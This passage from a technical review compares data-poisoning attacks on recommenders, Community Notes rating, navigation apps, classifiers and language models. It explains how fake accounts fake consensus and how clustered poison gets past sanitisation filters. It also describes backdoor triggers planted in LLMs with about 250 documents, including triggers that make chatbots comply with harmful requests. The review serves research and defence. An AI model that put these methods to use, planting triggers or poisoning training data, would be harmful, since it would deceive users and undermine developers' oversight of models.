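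Fake reviews do buyers the same harm whichever of these routes they take, and US law does not distinguish between the routes. Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned buying and selling fake reviews and allowed the agency to seek civil penalties. The rule can deter sellers and review brokers within reach of US courts, but recommenders still need defenses against fake reviews from others.

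### False traffic and false listeners

Navigation apps estimate congestion from the positions and speeds of their users' phones, so they are crowdsourcing systems whose contributors mostly don't know they are contributing. In 2016, Gang Wang, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, showed that software posing as many phones could make the app Waze report traffic jams that did not exist. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video in which he pulled a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin while Google Maps showed the nearly empty streets as congested. Neither case involved a criminal or commercial attacker, and Weckert's video does not show how many drivers took another route.

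People usually create fake listeners on music services to make money. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using automated accounts to play AI-generated songs billions of times and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. According to the charges, he spread the plays over thousands of songs so that none would attract attention. Someone trying to promote a song would instead concentrate the plays on it. Plays meant to collect royalties can still enter the data a music service uses to learn its listeners' habits, but the amount collected doesn't show how much the plays changed the service's recommendations.

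### How Community Notes scores a note

On X, volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. X instead looks for notes that people with opposing views find helpful, using matrix factorisation. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula as

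predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Ratings count as 1, 0.5 or 0. μ is the overall average, and *i*ᵤ measures how generous the rater is. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation. *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness score, which captures support that the raters' viewpoints and generosity do not explain. X normally shows a note if this score exceeds 0.40. Meta uses the same core method.

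If the raters' values stay fixed, a note's score comes from fitting a straight line to its ratings, with the raters' viewpoints on the horizontal axis. The slope of the line is *f*ₙ. If the raters are neither generous nor harsh, the line's height at viewpoint zero, minus μ, is *i*ₙ. Suppose ten people at viewpoint 0.5 call a note helpful and ten at −0.5 call it unhelpful. The line's height at viewpoint zero is then 0.5. With μ at 0.17, and ignoring the penalties that keep the numbers small, the score is 0.33, so X doesn't show the note. More "helpful" ratings from viewpoint 0.5 wouldn't change the score, however many there were, but two "helpful" ratings from viewpoint −0.5 would raise it to 0.41, and the note would appear.

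This protects the system from a large group voting the same way. But X infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, so an attacker can build up accounts that seem to disagree with one another and then have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus.

They simulated this attack using X's real ratings up to January 2025, without running it on the live site. Their simulated accounts reached viewpoints from about −0.4 to 0.4. They calculated how many recent notes an attacker could push above the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. Each row in the table includes the notes in the rows above it.

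| Notes with a score below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The abstract's figure of 10.7% for lower-quality notes assumes accounts with more extreme viewpoints than the simulated ones achieved, so 7.0% is better supported. The attack could push more than a quarter of all notes below the threshold over it, but many of these already scored close to 0.40, and some may have deserved to appear. It could not do this for any note that raters had clearly rejected.

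Selvam and colleagues also found that rating a note "not helpful" can sometimes raise its score, which they call undesirable. This can happen when nearly all of a note's raters have similar views and like it. If someone with a more extreme version of the same views then rejects it, the best-fitting line tilts, and the line's height at viewpoint zero goes up.

### Safeguards and their cost

Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note would cost about $30.50, nearly all of it for maintaining ten phone-verified accounts. The estimate covers only the core formula, but X also looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. These checks matter most to an attacker who wants to reuse accounts to spread the cost over many notes. Another rule requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the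 viewpoint scale, but synthetic consensus largely meets that requirement by design.

As part of the research, X added another safeguard, which calculates a second score from ratings it requested from contributors and withholds a note if this score differs too much from the ordinary one. Attackers can choose which notes to rate, but not which ones X asks them about. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the estimated cost to about $3,000. Raising the threshold would also make attacks harder, but it would delay or block good notes.

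Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes for X's owner, xAI, and a fifth was an intern there. This gave them access to people who could fix the weakness, but also an interest in presenting the fixed system as safe. Their simulations measure how vulnerable the core formula is, not how often an attack would succeed against all the safeguards together. The simulations also assume that nobody else rates the note after the attack, whereas a bad note that becomes visible would attract new ratings, which could soon remove it.

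### Keeping helpful notes hidden

An attacker may also want to stop a correction from appearing. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* by running X's published code on artificial ratings. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, matching the number of ratings per note and per rater to the real data. They set each note's true helpfulness themselves, so they could count the code's mistakes, which is impossible with real notes.

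Some raters were hostile and marked down notes they recognised as helpful. When they targeted all such notes, they could keep every helpful note from appearing if they made up about 12% of raters. When they targeted only notes from one side of the viewpoint scale, they had to make up about 20% to hide all of that side's helpful notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. If the honest raters were politically divided or preferred notes from one side, a hostile share as low as 5% could hide nine in ten of the targeted notes.

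X tries to exclude unreliable raters by checking whether at least two thirds of their ratings match the final decisions. This works only while hostile raters are few, because a large enough group changes the final decisions and so makes its own ratings appear accurate. The liar in the earlier truth-discovery example gained weight in much the same way.

These percentages represent far more accounts than the ten in *Gaming Consensus* because the attackers have different goals. Ten accounts can push one borderline note over the threshold, while Truong's hostile raters suppress a whole category of notes. About 1.15 million people had rated notes by June 2025, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 accounts and 20% about 231,000. A real campaign might need far fewer, because the simulation scattered hostile raters at random, while real contributors choose what to rate and a small group could concentrate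 on the notes it cares about. But the simulated raters could recognise a note's true helpfulness and viewpoint, which real attackers would sometimes misjudge.

Even without hostile raters, the code failed to publish roughly a third of the helpful notes in the most favourable of the realistic simulations, and more when raters varied widely in generosity. A low publication rate alone therefore does not indicate manipulation. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in published notes from one side, which dropped from about 20% to 1% in their simulated campaign. But X would need to know which side each note was on, and attacks also make its estimates of that less accurate.

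Truong and colleagues also cite reports that real contributors give notes low ratings for political reasons. It is hard to tell whether these raters were attacking the system or sincerely found the notes unhelpful. Fake reviews are easier to classify as attacks because a seller paid for them.

### Optimised attacks on live services

Researchers ran the optimised attack that produced false joint visits on five websites, using linear optimisation rather than influence functions. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) provide a partial second example in *Reverse Attack*. They collected recommendations from live websites through ordinary use and trained a surrogate model to imitate them, without knowing the algorithm or having its training data. For ethical reasons, they tested their attack only on stored datasets, where it worked against all nine recommendation algorithms they tried. Their results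 suggest that keeping an algorithm secret offers limited protection, but they did not test whether the poisoned data would get past a real site's filters.

None of the studies of real manipulation discussed here reports sellers or other attackers using influence functions or optimising their choice of filler items. This is weak evidence about what attackers do, because researchers see the reviews but seldom learn how attackers planned them. Still, a seller has little need for such methods if bought reviews raise sales by persuading shoppers directly. Optimisation would be more useful to an attacker with few accounts who targets a system whose users never see individual ratings.

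## Comparison with the poisoning of neural classifiers

A neural classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs or emails, into classes. Attackers can poison one with the same mathematics that works on recommenders. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, note that their attack on a classifier is equivalent, for continuous data, to the attack by Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines and the one by Li and colleagues on collaborative filtering. Any difference in how classifiers and recommenders respond to poisoning would therefore have to come from something other than the gradient used in these attacks.

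An attacker may want to make a classifier less accurate in general, change its answer for one chosen input, or plant a trigger, a pattern that changes the output whenever it appears in the input. Backdoors in network-flow classifiers use such triggers.

### Lowering overall accuracy

The simplest way to make a classifier less accurate is to train it on wrongly labelled examples. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that calculated which labels to flip and increased classification error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 on three datasets. A common defence is to remove unusual examples before training, and many attacks fail against it because their designers did not account for it.

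Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past such filters. In one test, the defender had 4,137 Enron emails for training a spam classifier, and the attacker could add 3% more. The defender used one of five detectors to remove the most unusual-looking 5% of each class, then trained a linear support vector machine on the rest. The error on 1,035 test emails still rose from 3% to 24%. On 25,000 film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%.

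One of the attacks' two tricks is to put the poison in tight clusters, which evades detectors that remove points far from their nearest neighbours. If a detector measures the distance to the fifth nearest neighbour, six identical points all have a distance of zero. Fake users hid one another in much the same way when a defender estimated the effect of removing them one at a time. Koh and colleagues prove that clustering need not weaken the attack. For this kind of classifier with two classes, and under mild conditions on the filter, copies of two points can have the same effect as any more varied set of poison points.

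Other detectors measure each example's distance from its class's average, which a few added points can hardly move. The attacker evades these detectors by moving each poisoned example along the influence-function gradient and returning it to the nearest acceptable point whenever the detector would reject it. With 1% poison, this attack raised the spam filter's error to 13%. A version without the clustering and other improvements never raised the error above 10%, even with 3% poison.

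The influence attack was too slow for the film reviews, so Koh and colleagues also developed faster methods. In one, the attacker first chooses faulty parameters that give a high test error but a low training error, then looks for poisoned data that would make training produce them. The attack on preference labels for language models uses the same method.

These results assume a powerful attacker who has the clean training data and the test data and knows how the defender trains the model. The classifiers were linear models, so the figures may not apply to deep networks.

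### Changing the answer for one input

Koh and Liang attacked a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish. They had trained only the top layer of an existing neural network, Inception v3, on 900 photographs of each animal. The classifier correctly classified 591 of 600 test photographs. For each of the 591, they tried to change the answer by altering a few training photographs, without changing any labels. They used the influence-function gradient to decide the direction in which to change each pixel, and retrained the top layer after every step.

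| Training photographs altered | Share of the training data | Test photographs misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.56% | 590 of 591 |

Koh and Liang attacked each test photograph separately, with its own poisoned training set. When they instead altered one training photograph to attack 30 pictures of Koh's dog at once, the classifier's prediction changed for 16 of them.

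The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, and their pixel values were identical after rounding to 8 bits, the precision of most image files. Saving a poisoned photograph in an ordinary file would probably erase the poison, so an attacker who can only upload pictures to a website could not carry out the attack in this form. The changes were much larger in the network's internal features, where a defender might be able to detect them.

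Success also depends on how much of the network the victim retrains. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested published attacks on classifiers under the same conditions, because earlier papers had used settings too different to compare. They found the attacks highly sensitive to details of the test. Attacks that often worked when the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network mostly failed when the victim trained the whole network from scratch. Koh and Liang's 57% comes from the easier setting, in which only the last layer is retrained.

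### Planting a trigger

A language model is in effect a classifier that picks the next word or part of a word. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. A successfully poisoned model produces normal text until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

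The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Larger models trained on more text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and only 0.00016% of the largest's. If an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, as earlier researchers had assumed, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that switches a model's output from English to German. They also fine-tuned chatbots so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

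Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether triggers planted during pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would need the developer to collect the documents and not filter them out. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) concludes that poison injected through third parties can reach training data at a practical scale.

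### Steering models by editing their training data

In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) returned to Koh and Liang's idea of editing existing examples, but used approximations of influence functions that work on larger networks. They call Fang and colleagues' attack on recommenders the most similar earlier work.

They started with a small image classifier trained on 45,000 pictures in ten classes. For each test picture and each class the attacker might want, they used influence scores to select 100 training pictures, or 0.2% of the total, and altered their pixels. They then repeated only the last of ten passes through the training data. The probability of the chosen class rose in all 2,000 trials, and the model predicted that class in 37% of them, up from 10%.

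The starting figure is 10% because each picture was tested against all ten classes, and the model's original prediction matched one of them. In the other 1,800 trials, the attack changed the prediction to the chosen class 547 times, a success rate of 30%.

Selecting pictures by influence worked much better than selecting them at random, so the scores contributed more here than in the S-attack. But a cruder method, replacing the 100 pictures with copies of the test picture wrongly labelled as the chosen class, generally raised the probability of that class more than the subtle edits did. The subtle edits also lost much of their effect when Rosser and colleagues repeated more of the training. They transferred only weakly between two types of network, even though those results show the best of three test pictures for each pair of classes.

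The attack was much weaker on a small language model trained on children's stories. Rosser and colleagues edited 100 stories, changing about 19 tokens in each, to make the model predict one animal in place of another. The probabilities usually moved in the intended direction, but the ranking of the two words changed in only about 0.1% of places. One edited story began "Once upon a stern there one", which a filter for improbable text should catch, although the paper suggests that such attacks may get past these filters.

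*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes the same limits and cites recent findings that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting a language model's training examples. So far, influence functions have been more useful for poisoning recommenders and small classifiers than for poisoning language models.

### The four kinds of system side by side

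The table covers the attacks that researchers have tested, which are not necessarily the ones that real attackers would choose.

| | Recommenders | Crowd-labelling systems | Anomaly detectors | Neural classifiers and language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must know | Item averages for simple attacks; some or all ratings for optimised ones | The method and some honest answers for optimised attacks | Local traffic for well-timed chaff; the whole detector in the tests on plants | The data and a similar model for subtle edits; almost nothing for a simple trigger |
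| What the attacker can alter | Ratings, clicks and reviews from fake accounts | Answers or votes from the attacker's workers | Traffic or readings from a machine the attacker controls | Added or edited examples, sometimes with false labels |
| How much is needed | Usually 0.3–5% fake users | About 10% of workers for a large shift in one test; hundreds or thousands of votes on a leaderboard | 4–10% extra traffic on a route, or from one to dozens of batches of readings | 1–10 of 1,800 pictures for one answer; 3% of the data for general errors; 250 documents for a trigger |
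| What the attacker gains | A place on more people's lists | A wrong label, estimate or rank | An intrusion that raises no alarm | General errors, one wrong answer or a hidden behaviour |
| Who sees the result | Ordinary users | The buyer of the labels, or visitors to a leaderboard | Nobody, if the attack works | Any user, or only someone who submits the chosen input or trigger |
| How long it lasts | Until the operator removes the data or honest activity outweighs it; rarely tested | As long as the answers stay in use; rarely tested | Until retraining on clean data restores the old picture of normal activity | Until retraining; clean data weakened one trigger slowly |
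| How well poison transfers | Often well, though sometimes no better than simple attacks | Rarely tested | Rarely tested | Weakly for subtle edits; well across model sizes for a simple trigger |

Labels for the attacker's knowledge are not comparable between fields, so an attack in one field can rest on much stronger assumptions than an attack with the same label in the other. Ramirez and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who may know the model, its parameters and its training data but not the defence, whereas Cheng and colleagues use it for an attacker who does not know the parameters.

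Promoting a product works only if many people see it, so an operator can watch for items that suddenly appear on more recommendation lists. By contrast, an attacker who plants a trigger or hides an intrusion wants nothing to look different until the moment of use. Testing a model on ordinary inputs will not reveal a trigger that those inputs do not contain.

Poison seems to transfer best when it directly shows the result the attacker wants. A top rating for the target item raises that item on most recommenders, and a document that pairs a trigger with gibberish trains both small and large models to produce gibberish after the trigger. By contrast, edits calculated from one model's gradients depend on details that another model may not share. Tang and colleagues' poison for recommenders is a partial exception. It was carefully optimised and still transferred well, but it also included the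 target items in every fake profile.

### Do public ratings explain the differences?

A few dozen fake users can get an item recommended to thousands of people, while many poisoning attacks on classifiers change the prediction for a single input. One possible reason is that ratings are often public, so the attacker can see much of the recommender's training data.

Access to the data is probably not the main reason recommenders are easier to poison than classifiers. When the recommender used matrix factorisation on sparse data, fake users with random filler items, which can be chosen without seeing the ratings, did nearly as well as an optimised attack. Rosser and colleagues had the full training data for their image classifier and still changed only 30% of the predictions. Some developers of language models publish their exact data sources and filtering tools. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned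 through Computational Propaganda* warns that attackers could use this information to improve their methods, but leaves open how much it would help. Souly and colleagues' trigger did not require it.

Public data makes optimised attacks stronger, as the RecAD benchmark and the simulations of false joint visits showed. But simple attacks would still be possible if operators published less.

### Does ranking make recommenders more fragile?

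A recommender outputs a ranking, so a small increase in an item's score can put it on a list if it was already close to the cutoff, while a much larger increase may not be enough for an item far below.

A classifier's prediction also changes only when a probability crosses a threshold. With two classes, a photograph that the model considers 51% likely to show a dog is relabelled as a fish if that probability drops by two points, while one at 99% needs a drop of more than 49 points. The *Infusion* results fit this pattern, since the attack raised the chosen class's probability every time but usually not by enough to change the prediction. Rosser and colleagues also found that the attack worked less well against models that were already confident. Koh and Liang noticed that ambiguous training photographs, such as one showing both a dog and a fish, were effective to alter because the model's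 high loss on them gave them more influence.

The main difference between poisoning a recommender and poisoning a classifier may be the number of thresholds an attacker can cross at once. Each user has a separate list with its own threshold, so one change to an item's vector can push the item onto hundreds of lists, and a seller seldom minds which ones. An attacker who wants one photograph misclassified has only one threshold to cross. This would explain why promoting an item looks so effective when researchers count the users affected, even if each user's list is no easier to change than a classifier's answer.

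### Does the amount of honest data matter most?

The third explanation is that a few fake users can raise or lower an item that has few ratings, while a classifier's prediction usually depends on many examples. The evidence is stronger for the claim about recommenders than for the claim about classifiers.

Honest data increases the Hessian only in the directions it covers, so it limits the effect of poison only in those directions. In the worked example of a single item, thousands of honest ratings left the fake users with almost no effect. Ratings of other items would make no difference if the users' vectors stayed fixed, so four fake users would move an item with the same honest ratings just as far on a service with a million users as on one with a thousand.

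Even a classifier trained on many examples can have directions with little honest data. Koh and Liang found that their attack moved training photographs in directions where the data varied little. Their top layer had 2,048 input features but only 1,800 training photographs, and they expected the attack to become harder with more examples. The datasets in the filtering study also differ in how many examples they have relative to features.

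| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Examples per feature | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 16.6 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 0.9 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron emails | 4,137 | 5,116 | 0.8 | 2.9% | 24% |
| Film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 0.3 | 11.9% | 29% |

The figures for digits and for dogs and fish come from the influence attack, and the other two come from the study's best results. The digits dataset was the only one that resisted poisoning and the only one with many examples per feature. Its 1s and 7s are also easy to tell apart, which could equally explain the result, and four datasets are too few to separate the two causes.

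Triggers fit the explanation better still. Suppose a linear model has a weight *w* for a phrase that no honest example contains, and each of *k* poisoned examples calls for a *w* of 1. With the other weights fixed and a penalty of 1, training minimises

*k*(1 − *w*)² + *w*², which gives *w* = *k*/(*k* + 1)

Four poisoned examples raise the weight to 0.8 whether there are a thousand honest examples or a billion, because none of the honest ones contradicts them. A language model is far more complicated, but the same reasoning would explain why the effect depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

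Souly and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that larger models make up for the extra clean text by learning more from each example. Their tests suggest that this is not the whole explanation. When they kept model size fixed and varied the clean data from half to twice the usual amount, the attack was about equally effective. The fine-tuning results, in which the clean data for one model varied a hundredfold, support the same conclusion.

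*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* raises a related concern about languages with little text online, where an attacker could more easily supply a large share of a model's training data. Crowd labels are similarly vulnerable because there may be only ten honest answers to outweigh a false one. In the backbone network, chaff could take over the fourth main direction, which accounted for the least traffic variation.

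A shortage of honest data does not always make an attack succeed. Unpopular venues on Gowalla were harder to promote than popular ones on most recommenders, probably because they started so far below the cutoff for any user's list. The second and third explanations therefore apply together. Sparse data lets the attacker move a score further, and the threshold determines whether that movement changes the output. No experiment here varied sparsity and the threshold separately across all four kinds of system, so their relative importance is uncertain.

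### Why the success rates have no common scale

Three of the results above are nearly equal as percentages but differ in their practical effect. The S-attack with 0.5% fake users put a Yelp item on 22.6% of recommendation lists, chaff hid 24% of floods from the backbone detector, and poisoned emails raised a spam filter's error to 24%. A seller would be very pleased with the first result. An attacker with only one chance to get a flood past the backbone detector would probably fail. The spam filter would misclassify about one email in four, and few people would keep using it.

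A hit ratio is a share of users, a missed-detection rate is a share of intrusions, and a trigger success rate is a share of the inputs that contain the trigger. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, an attack with a 100% success rate changes one answer in a million. That may be enough for the attacker, who can type the trigger whenever it is useful.

Squared label error depends on the units of the labels and is not a proportion. The attack on the Emotion dataset caused a squared error of 93.69 on a scale from −100 to 100. On a scale from −1 to 1, the same shift would give 0.0094. Souly and colleagues measured the effect of their gibberish trigger by the rise in perplexity, which indicates how improbable the text is and has no fixed maximum. They counted a rise above 50 as a success.

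The starting values also differ. Before poisoning, the backbone detector missed 4% of floods, the average Yelp target was on 0.15% of lists, and *Infusion* started at 10% by design. Subtracting these values would help, but a recommended restaurant would still not be equivalent to an undetected flood. Equating them would require estimates of the harm from each success and the cost of each fake user, worker, week of chaff or document, which these studies seldom provide. Attacks can be ranked fairly only when they share a measure, starting point, budget and training procedure, as in a common benchmark.
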